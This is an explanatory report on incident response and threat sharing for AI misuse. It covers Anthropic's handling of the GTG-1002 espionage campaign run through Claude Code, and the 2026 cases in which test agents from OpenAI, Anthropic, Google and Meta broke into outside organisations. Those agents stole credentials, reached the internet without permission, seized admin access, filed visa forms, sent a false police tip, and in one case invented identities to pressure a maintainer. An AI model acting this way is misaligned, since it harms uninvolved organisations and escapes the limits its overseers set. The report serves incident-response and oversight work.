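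A reseller adds a step between the provider and the people affected. Imagine that one of the four other tenants whose assistants gave out records is a software firm that built booking assistants for forty small hotels. The provider tells the software firm, the firm tells the hotels, and each hotel tells its guests. The provider can't skip a step, because it may not know that the hotels exist, let alone have their guests' email addresses. Each company will want to investigate before passing the notice on, and if one of them does nothing, the guests never hear. The European rules give a company 72 hours to notify the regulator but set no fixed deadline for telling individuals. A provider could require resellers by contract to pass on notices within, say, two days, and could publish a general notice in case they don't.

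If a cloud company hosts the model, the developer holds none of the guests' data and these laws normally don't require it to notify them, even though it may understand the flaw best. The laws also leave out people harmed by misuse that involves no data breach. Someone who receives a fraudulent text message written by a model is not a customer of any company in the chain, and the provider often doesn't know who received it.

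### Restoring service and reviewing the incident

Nelson and colleagues recommend confirming that a repair works before restoring a service, bringing essential services back in the right order, and monitoring the restored systems. The person leading the response and the managers of the affected product would normally decide together when to restore service. They face pressure to hurry because the delay harms the tenants who lost record lookup. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a developer limits requests for several months while it identifies the people responsible, and this affects most of its customers even though they did nothing wrong.

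In the travel case, the review might find that the assistant could read every booking when it needed only those of the person asking. The provider cannot fix that from its own servers, because the agency decided what the assistant could read. A filter blocks only the method the provider knows about and leaves the weakness in place, so all twelve tenants need an explanation, including the seven whose assistants disclosed no data. The strongest practical argument against silent repairs is that tenants that hear nothing will leave their assistants as they are, and the next method may get past the filter.

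Reviews also improve detection. After analysing accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic updated the classifiers built into Claude to detect the highest-risk actors. A company that starts planning on the day of the incident will respond slowly. The Frontier Model Forum notes that requiring companies to report incidents does not give them the capacity to respond, and advises them to write procedures and establish outside contacts beforehand.

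### Anthropic's response to GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

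Anthropic investigated the campaign's extent for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations "as appropriate" and working with the authorities. Nelson and colleagues explain that leaving an attacker active yields evidence, but the attacker may use the time to get into more systems. Anthropic reduced that risk by banning accounts one at a time, but this warned the group early. It has not said how many accounts there were, how long the last one stayed open, or whether all thirty targets were notified, so outsiders can't tell whether ten days was fast.

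Notifying the victims probably mattered more than banning the group. A ban ends a group's access to Claude but not to networks it has already entered, and Anthropic found signs that this group had handed such network access to other teams. Only the victims could shut those teams out, and to do that they first had to know about the intrusion.

Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, began building tools to detect automated attacks earlier, and informed industry partners. It published its account on November 13, about two months after the detection. The next day it corrected the shorter version, where it had given the rate as thousands of requests per second. At its peak, the group had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

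Security researchers complained that they could neither check the report nor use it. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that it contained no indicators and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. A researcher who writes as djnn listed what such reports normally include, such as web domains, digital fingerprints of malicious files, and the tools the attackers used, and said the report had none of them. The Stack reported djnn's criticism and noted that a month earlier the security company Volexity had published a report, with indicators, on another suspected Chinese group using AI.

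Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. This partly answers the complaint about use, and caution is reasonable because attackers can also learn from published indicators what to change. But a chemical manufacturer outside those agreements, in an industry the group had targeted, had no indicators to search for in its own records unless Anthropic contacted it directly.

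Private sharing does much less to address the complaint that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said that nobody outside could tell which tasks AI had sped up. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open models regulated. He offered no evidence about the attack itself. Still, Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model look capable, and readers had only its word for the 80 to 90% figure. Klein himself stressed how much work people had done, especially in building the software that directed Claude.

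Anthropic's September 2026 report gives defenders more to search for, including the names of malicious programs that a Russian espionage group used. But the group also used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its programs and to rebuild any that were detected. A published list of such a group's file fingerprints may therefore be out of date soon after defenders receive it.

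## Who acts when a company's AI agents harm another organisation?

Anthropic could ban the GTG-1002 group because the group was using its service. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed incidents with nobody to ban. Their own AI agents had got into other organisations' systems or sent those organisations false information, mostly during training or testing, and nobody had told the agents to interact with them. In such cases the developer has caused the harm and also has the fullest record of it. The victim may notice nothing, or may notice an intruder without knowing whose it is.

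### What happened, and how long it took to come out

During a hacking test in July, OpenAI's agents went looking for the answers on Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets, and took credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents also got into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud platform. In an earlier post, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services that the agents had used during the attack.

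On June 18, an OpenAI agent entered a public portal for Australian Medicare statistics. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said the agent did not access any personal information.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. At one, a model extracted credentials and got into a live database containing several hundred rows of data. Another model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further. A third broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

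In October, Anthropic reported more, milder cases. One model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, but the department processed none of them. Another had sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, but a spam filter caught it. Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company, and Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

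The table gives the main dates, with the number of days since the event in parentheses. When an event is dated only by month, the range covers the whole month.

| Developer and victim | Event | Developer found out | Developer told the victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 (9) | July 20 or 21 (9–10) | July 16, by Hugging Face (5); July 21, by OpenAI (10) |
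| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 18 | By September 10 | September 10 (84) | September 24, by Australia's prime minister (98) |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April, for the earliest | July 24 (85–114) | July 27, reaching two of the three (88–117) | July 30 (91–120) |
| Anthropic, State Department | May, for the earliest | Late September (about 4 months) | October 8 (130–160) | October 9 (131–161) |
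| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 (72) | October 7 (81) | October 9 (83) |
| Google, three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September 18 (110–140) |
| Meta, one company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August 5 |

Reports disagree about the dates of the visa forms. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, which would make the longest delay more than a year. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, places them "across May and August", which implies August 2026. The table uses Hoefer's dates.

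Most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incidents. Anthropic took about three months to discover the break-ins at the three organisations, then three days to start telling them. In Philadelphia, 72 of the 81 days passed before anyone at the company knew about the tip. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic and then found it in their records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

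The cause of the delay is less clear in the Medicare case. OpenAI was investigating its agents by July 19 but didn't tell Australia until 53 days later, so either the investigation or the decision to notify was slow. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long.

Late notice can leave a victim without the logs it needs to investigate. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, says that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. With 90-day retention, Australia would have had six days left to save its log of the break-in. The State Department's logs from May would have been gone, as would any log of what Anthropic's models did at the three organisations before April 28.

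### Working out whose agent it was

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days. Its log of the attack held more than 17,000 events, and the thousands of small, fast actions pointed to an autonomous agent. But on July 16 the company still didn't know which model was involved. It suggested that the agent ran on either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model, and it reported the case to law enforcement. Nobody at the company seems to have suspected that the agent came from a test at a leading American developer.

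OpenAI had the rest of the evidence but had not looked at it. Its test was still running on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, when an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network prompted an investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that it had already revoked them, and so discovered that their agents were the attackers. OpenAI says it made the connection on July 20.

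This kind of attribution is about as firm as attribution gets, because the same credentials appear in records that two organisations made separately. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, had less evidence. It reported on September 25 that agents appearing to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. Three days later it told the Canadian government about failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on May 28 and June 9. It said these attempts were consistent with activity it had recently attributed to OpenAI's agents, but that it could not confidently link them to the company.

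Transluce was right to be cautious, because agents from different developers may approach a task in similar ways, and a person running an open-weight model could produce the same traces. OpenAI, which said it was reviewing the findings, could probably settle the Canadian question by searching its agents' records for the archive's address on those two dates. Few people would doubt a match if OpenAI reported one, but a company's statement that it had found nothing would be harder to check.

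An administrator at an archive who notices the failed attempts on the day they happen will find a time and a network address in the server's log. The address probably belongs to a cloud company, which knows which customer was using it but will seldom tell a stranger. If the agent came through somebody else's account, as OpenAI's did on one of the four services, the address leads to another victim. An administrator who correctly guesses that a developer's agent is responsible must still guess which developer and find someone there who will answer.

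Several fairly simple measures would help:

- Agents could identify themselves. Search engines' crawlers already send a name and a contact page with their requests, and a test agent could add a code for the particular run. The State Department and the Philadelphia police could then have traced their forms the same day.
- Developers could send all their agents' internet traffic through a few published addresses and keep a log of it. A victim could look up the address, and the developer could look up the request. This would also expose impostors who copied another company's label.
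- Each developer could staff a contact point for outsiders who suspect its agents, with a promise to search its records within a day or so.
- A victim could send one query to every large developer at once, so that it didn't have to guess.

The first two measures work when the developer has given the agent internet access on purpose. They would have done little to help Hugging Face, whose attackers were not supposed to be online and used other people's credentials. In such cases, the contact point and the common query matter most, because they don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

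Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the attack. Its staff first gave the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models. Providers could vet likely victims' security teams in advance, and Hugging Face advises other companies to have a model ready that they can run themselves.

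### Who checks the developer's account

OpenAI brought in outsiders early. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped it check what the agents had done on OpenAI's own network, at Hugging Face and elsewhere. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour and published a 91-page analysis on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its 37-page technical report. But OpenAI had asked them to cover only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

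That week includes the attack but leaves out much of what an outsider would want to know about the company. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp how significant this was, and the tests resumed. After July 13, the agents turned back to OpenAI's systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew its account of the missed warnings from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them, but it chose the dates the reviewers examined, and an investigator free to set those dates would surely have started in May.

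Hugging Face's log provides another check on OpenAI because Hugging Face, the victim, made it independently. The public has no equivalent for Anthropic's three break-ins. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything, and Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts to protect the victims, though it promised to release one with light redactions. In its July report, Anthropic said only that it was discussing an independent review with METR, which would include access to all the transcripts. At the end of August, it was still planning that review.

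In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, objected that nobody outside the company could test its claim that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the break-ins. He asked Anthropic to publish METR's findings in full. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing contractor had seen unusual traffic before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs.

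### The shared contractor and the searches that followed

The contractor was Irregular, a start-up that runs security tests for AI developers. It ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models broke into real companies. A company spokesperson said Meta's case involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

Three competitors had a similar problem, and Irregular, which worked for all of them, was well placed to warn them. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27. Meta disclosed its case nine days later. Google confirmed its own on September 18, 53 days after Anthropic's notice to Irregular, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. It is unclear when Irregular alerted each client, and Google may have known, and told the three companies, long before it told the public. A developer could reduce this uncertainty with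 a contract that requires its tester to report a fault found in one client's tests to every client it might affect, within a set number of days and without naming the first client. Otherwise, the tester could use its duty of confidentiality to each client as an excuse for waiting.

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malware. Anthropic disclosed this on October 23 after an internal review. When one organisation tests a model that another built, each can assume that the other will contact the person affected, so they should agree beforehand who will do it.

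There is good evidence that one company's disclosure has led another to check its own tests at least once. Anthropic says it began reviewing its tests on July 23 in response to OpenAI's announcement of July 21. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified the three break-ins by the next day. The full review covered 141,006 test runs. Casar drew a harsher conclusion from the same dates, that nothing suggested Anthropic would ever have caught the incidents on its own. Both readings seem fair, since the evidence had been in Anthropic's files since April and the company found it within a day of looking.

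Meta made its disclosure six days after Anthropic, but the contractor's warning explains the timing as well as the publicity does. Google made its disclosure after a journalist's question. Hugging Face's announcement contributed little to OpenAI's own discovery, as it had been public for three days before OpenAI's internal alert went off.

A company's findings also depend on where it looks. Anthropic first reviewed its cybersecurity tests, then tests in which models have internet access by design. It searched the second group for harm as serious as the July cases before looking for smaller problems, such as unwanted forms. It therefore took 67 days to find the Philadelphia tip, which the model had sent five days before the review began. If the August visa forms do date from 2026, 19 of the 20 reached the State Department during the review. Stopping the cybersecurity tests did not affect agents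 that were practising on web forms.

### The October 2026 practices

On October 16, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice for such cases. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that breach the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep people in charge. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The practices also cover near misses, where a control incident was a foreseeable or imminent risk.

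The definition fits the visa forms well. It fits the three break-ins at Anthropic less clearly, because the company had told its models to attack a fictional target, told them they were in a simulation, and set no limits on where to look. Anthropic describes these cases as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. They probably still count, since nobody directed the models to attack real companies and the agencies' examples include weaknesses caused by human error. If an outsider tricks an agent into an action, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident. A victim can't tell on the first day whether it was a control incident, and needs the same help either way.

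National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises all ten practices. Once something has gone wrong, a developer should:

1. shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents;
2. preserve the model, its working environment and time-stamped logs, including actions that the controls rejected;
3. have people verify the main facts, and cross-check with models from a different family;
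4. investigate whether similar agents took part or had the same failure;
5. revoke the credentials the agent obtained, rebuild what it compromised and close any way back in;
6. restart only after testing the new controls, for example by replaying the incident to see whether they would catch it;
7. notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff;
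8. make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about incidents and near misses.

The developer should also inform the public where appropriate and, in the words of The Vanguard USA, "as early as feasible". The agencies want reporting to happen alongside the other work, not after it.

The advice on restarting is most relevant to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system by July 8 and resumed its tests, and the agents were back on the internet the same day, three days before they broke into Hugging Face. A replay of the agents' earlier actions might well have exposed the gap. The agencies also recommend clear criteria for what counts as an incident and how severe it is. With such criteria, the team that saw the agents misbehave in late May might have raised the alarm before both the Medicare break-in and the attack on Hugging Face. Either measure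 could have prevented an incident, which matters more than earlier notification.

Continuous monitoring of agents' actions, some of it in real time, should have cut the long delays at Anthropic, since a search found the three break-ins so quickly. It might not have caught the Philadelphia tip, because a monitor looking for attacks could easily miss a web form. The duty to look for the same failure elsewhere and share lessons with testing contractors applies to Google's and Meta's cases, and could have shortened Google's by weeks if Google did not already know.

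The notification step would have saved less time, at least where the dates are known. Anthropic gave notice three days after discovery in one case and nine days after in another. The Medicare notice is the most likely exception, but even there a slow company could argue that it complied, because "notify" comes with no deadline. On October 9, a week before the practices appeared, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers that disclosing incidents immediately and repairing the harm was "not optional". PJ Media noted that the statement named no penalty. Whether any law already required notice in these cases depends on the victim and the data involved.

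The most useful advice for the archive's administrator may be in the second of the ten practices, where the agencies advise developers to create channels for receiving reports from affected third parties. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in the week of July 13 if it had known which developer to contact. The agencies also recommend sending agents' internet traffic through a monitored gateway, which would give a developer the log it needs to answer a report. Even with both steps in place, a victim would still need another way to find out which developer to contact.

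The practices "may also apply" to companies that only use agents, but the agencies did not write them mainly for those companies or for the victims. TechRadar's author points out that none of the victims was training or testing an agent. He advises organisations to keep their own logs for longer, check the developer's account against them, and cancel any access the agent obtained, since the developer can revoke only the credentials it controls. His company, Mitiga, sells security services, but the advice is sound. NIST plans further guidance on evidence, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

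He also advises organisations to make sure a developer can find them. Anthropic began notifying the victims on July 27 and was still trying to reach the third one when it published its report on July 30.

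## What has threat sharing in cybersecurity achieved?

Companies that defend computer networks have been warning one another about attackers for more than 25 years. They have done this through industry associations, a government data feed, emergency groups and private early-warning programmes, with quite different results.

### Industry centers since 1998

In May 1998, President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, on protecting systems such as power grids, banks and telephone networks. Private companies owned most of these systems and saw most of the attacks on them. Clinton told officials to encourage the owners to design and set up a single information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), but each industry preferred to build its own.

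Banks and other financial firms opened their sharing center, FS-ISAC, in 1999. It is a non-profit governed by a board drawn from its member firms. Members pay annual dues that rise with the size of the firm. Staff collect members' reports and pass the warnings on, leaving out the sender's name if the sender wishes. The dues fund the center but don't oblige members to report.

FS-ISAC's best-known success began in September 2012, when attackers flooded the websites of one large American bank after another with traffic. Banks hit early passed the details to the others, which could prepare filters before they were attacked. This account comes mainly from the participants, and nobody knows how the later banks would have fared without the shared details. Still, conditions were close to ideal for sharing, because the attackers used one method on similar victims in turn.

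The centers became more dependent on their members' money in 2025. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, stopped funding the ISAC for state and local governments at the end of September, and that center began charging for membership.

Telecom companies had shared information with the government through a joint center since 1984. In May 2026, eight of them, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, founded a separate body, the C2 ISAC, according to AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026). The companies' security chiefs make up its first board. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as a private place to discuss sensitive matters such as newly discovered flaws, and connects its founding with Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage operation against telecom networks. The founders expected to start work in June 2026, so it is too early to say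 whether they share more than before.

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's threat-sharing center, doubts that AI needs a new one. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its response to the Trump administration's 2025 proposal for an AI-ISAC, it points out that its members already discuss AI threats in dedicated forums. IT-ISAC also has a stake in the outcome, because a new center would take over some of its role.

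### The government's automatic feed

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free and voluntary service, since 2016. CISA now manages it under the 2015 Act, the US law on sharing cyber threat information. A participant's software submits an indicator, such as the address of a malicious server, and AIS automatically distributes it to the other participants' software. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), and the volumes include a smaller category of recommended defensive measures.

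| Year | Participants | Federal agencies among them | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 33 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 33 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 45 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 52 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 21 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 18 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 17 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 18 | 10.3 |

Two contributors account for most of the swings in volume. In 2022, a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and forwarded indicators from its own tenants. It supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one, more than 4 million in each. Without it, the 2024 total would have been little over 2 million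 at most. If it sent the same items to both collections, the total counts them twice.

The number of AIS participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep them. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. CISA agreed to decide by the end of June 2026 whether the service was worth keeping if the 2015 Act lapsed.

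More data would not necessarily have made AIS more useful. An earlier review by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that participation had grown in 2019 and 2020, but that CISA had made limited progress on improving information quality. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the review's finding that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". The private participants interviewed for the 2025 review called AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants approached gave feedback, none of them federal agencies, and satisfied users may well have been the most likely to respond. The inspector general's figures measure how much participants shared, but nobody has shown how many attacks this stopped.

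### How good are the lists?

Companies also buy or download free threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and 8 feeds of malicious files over nearly eight months.

The feeds overlapped little. Among IP addresses listed for scanning the internet for weak points, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for addresses that tried to guess passwords and over 97% in the other four categories, including spam and malware. Data from 2016 gave similar results.

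To measure what the feeds missed, the team used a network telescope, a block of over 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a good reason to contact an unused address, so a computer that contacts many of them in quick succession is probably scanning. In three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanners. All the scanning feeds together listed fewer than 2% of them, and only about 10% of those that had contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. Most of these feeds listed a typical scanner one to three days after the telescope first detected it, and the slowest feed took almost nine days.

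Accuracy varied too. Of the 47 address feeds, 33 contained at least one address that nobody could have reached over the internet when the feed first listed it, which suggests that many feeds were carelessly checked. Some feeds also listed addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Microsoft's Bing. This is a more serious problem for companies that block listed addresses automatically, because they would have cut their own staff off from ordinary websites.

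One of the file feeds came from Facebook's ThreatExchange, through which hundreds of organisations share data. Hardly any of its 944,257 files appeared in the other seven feeds. Li and colleagues looked up a sample in VirusTotal, a service that checks files with more than 70 antivirus scanners, and found that about half had been scanned but not flagged by any scanner. They suggest that the feed may concentrate on threats to Facebook itself, such as malicious browser extensions, which other companies have little reason to scan for, though the files may also have been harmless. An AI provider's list of abusive accounts could likewise be accurate even if it looked wrong to outsiders.

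Expensive feeds also overlapped little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 threat actors that both vendors claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds. When an indicator did appear in both, one vendor listed it a month after the other on average.

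If each vendor had found a random tenth of an actor's addresses, about 5% of the combined list would have appeared in both feeds. A lower overlap suggests that each found less than a tenth, though this estimate could be too low because the vendors protect different customers and so look in different places. Either way, combining feeds with so little in common should add a lot to each, as with the AI providers in the earlier calculation that each caught different people. But if every feed covers only a small part of the threat, the combined list still misses most of it.

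Customers cared less about these gaps than one might expect. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds and found that they preferred small, carefully chosen lists because their analysts had little time. On this evidence, an AI company will probably help its competitors more by sending them ten well-explained warnings than by sending ten thousand addresses.

### Rivals against a worm

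Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another without anyone's help. It appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers whose owners had not installed a patch Microsoft had released four weeks earlier. Every day, each infected computer generated the same list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one address on the day's list to take control of all the computers that reached it.

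Researchers worked out how Conficker generated its list of addresses, so they could calculate future ones and register them first. The security company FireEye had tried the same method with Microsoft, Verisign and others in 2008, against another network of infected computers. It worked for about two weeks, but FireEye lacked the money to continue, and the criminals regained control.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that DHS commissioned, describes how competitors divided the work of fighting the Conficker worm. Microsoft coordinated and released a clean-up tool. Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, competing operators of internet domains such as .com and .biz, blocked Conficker's addresses in their domains. ICANN, the body that oversees domain names, waived its fees. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, ran the mailing list, and Georgia Tech stored the data about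 infected computers because the companies regarded a university as neutral. By February 12, 2009, the group had registered every address Conficker would generate for the next ten days.

The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across 116 domains, most of them national, such as .in for India. The group had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 national registries to help. Nearly all of them did, and by April 1, when the new version began contacting the addresses, the group had blocked every one.

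But in March the group had missed two or three addresses on the older lists through human error, and the author had used the gaps to upgrade some of the infected computers. The new version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another, so blocking addresses mattered less. In April, the author used this route to install spam software and fake security warnings for about a month.

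Most members of the Conficker Working Group considered its work a success, since nobody used the worm's network of infected machines for a major attack. However, the Rendon Group's review relied mainly on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed the draft, and the worm's author may never have planned such an attack. The working group failed to clean up the infected machines, and at least five million remained infected, because only their owners or internet providers could act and nobody would pay for the work. Police never identified the worm's author.

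Members described several problems that AI providers could run into:

- By late March, at least 300 people were on the main mailing list. The group needed them, but decisions became harder and some members feared the author was reading along.
- Volunteers did most of the work at night and at weekends. Some members thought that two or three paid staff might have prevented the missed addresses.
- Companies accused each other of taking credit in the press.
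- Information went to the US government and little came back, except through personal contacts. One member summed up the government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

The group also shut down a few legitimate websites by mistake, though it seems to have restored them all quickly. It had no legal authority over those sites and relied on registries' willingness to act.

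### Telling people about a flaw before everyone knows

Publishing a software flaw as soon as it is found would help attackers as well as users. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher who finds the flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and publishes when the fix is ready or a deadline passes. Without a deadline, the maker could delay indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates when a maker doesn't answer or a flaw affects several makers, normally allows 45.

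The CVE list gives each publicly known security flaw a number, such as the one Microsoft published for the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. A hospital can then check whether an alert from one company and a patch from another concern the same flaw. The non-profit MITRE has run the list since 1999 with US government money, and hundreds of organisations can assign numbers, including software makers for their own products. Companies all over the world rely on the list, but it nearly lost its funding in April 2025, when MITRE's contract came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it.

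Threat actors have no equivalent list. Vendors use different names for the same groups, so Bouwman and colleagues had to match the names using a table that one security researcher maintains. They could link only about 30% of the indicators to a group in the table.

Attackers study each patch to find the flaw it repairs, so security companies want their defences ready when the patch appears. In 2008, Microsoft created the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to give selected companies technical details of flaws before the flaws become public. The details sometimes include proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw can be exploited. According to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), most members get 24 hours' notice and a few vetted members get up to two weeks. Red Hot Cyber (2025) puts the maximum at five days and the membership at about 100.

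In 2012, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member of MAPP, Hangzhou DPtech, for disclosing proof-of-concept code. In July 2025, attackers broke into more than 400 systems running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, raising the more serious suspicion that hackers had used MAPP alerts to exploit a flaw. A researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Microsoft told MAPP members about it on June 24, July 3 and July 7. According to ProPublica, Microsoft dated the first attacks to July 7, one day before it released a patch that turned out to be incomplete.

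Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the details. The dates are consistent with a leak, because the attackers had no patch to study on July 7, but they could also have found the flaw themselves or stolen the details elsewhere.

By late August, Microsoft had stopped giving proof-of-concept code to companies in countries that require firms to report flaws to the government, including China (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). These companies now get a general written description, and only when the patch comes out, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. Microsoft also said that it reviews members continuously and removes those that break their contracts. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that Chinese members were still worth having because they show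 the United States what China can do, but he saw little sign that anyone had checked which members behaved responsibly.

A warning is more likely to leak when it goes to a larger group. Suppose each member has a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of leaking a given warning, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, with 100 members and about 3% with six.

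### Why a firm might keep quiet

In 2003, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn published an economic analysis of firms that share security information. Sharing lets each firm reach the same level of protection for less money. But each firm also does better if it uses what the others have learned without sharing its own knowledge. They concluded that firms need some further incentive to keep to sharing agreements.

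Suppose sharing a warning costs a firm 2 in staff time and legal review and is worth 5 to the firm that receives it. The table shows what firms A and B gain.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 2, B gains 5 |
| A withholds | A gains 5, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

Whatever B does, A ends up 2 better off by withholding, and the same is true for B. So both withhold and get nothing, though each would gain 3 if both shared.

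This changes if the firms expect to deal with each other again. Suppose each shares until the other withholds, and then stops for good. A firm that always shares gains 3 in every round, while one that withholds gains 5 once and nothing afterwards. If *d* is the probability of another round, continued sharing is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total, which is at least 5 when *d* is 0.4 or more.

That assumes B notices at once when A withholds, which isn't realistic, because a firm that has found nothing also sends nothing. If B notices each lapse only with probability *q*, A does better by sharing only when *d*, the probability of another round, is at least 2/(2 + 3*q*). If *q* is 0.1, *d* has to be at least about 0.87.

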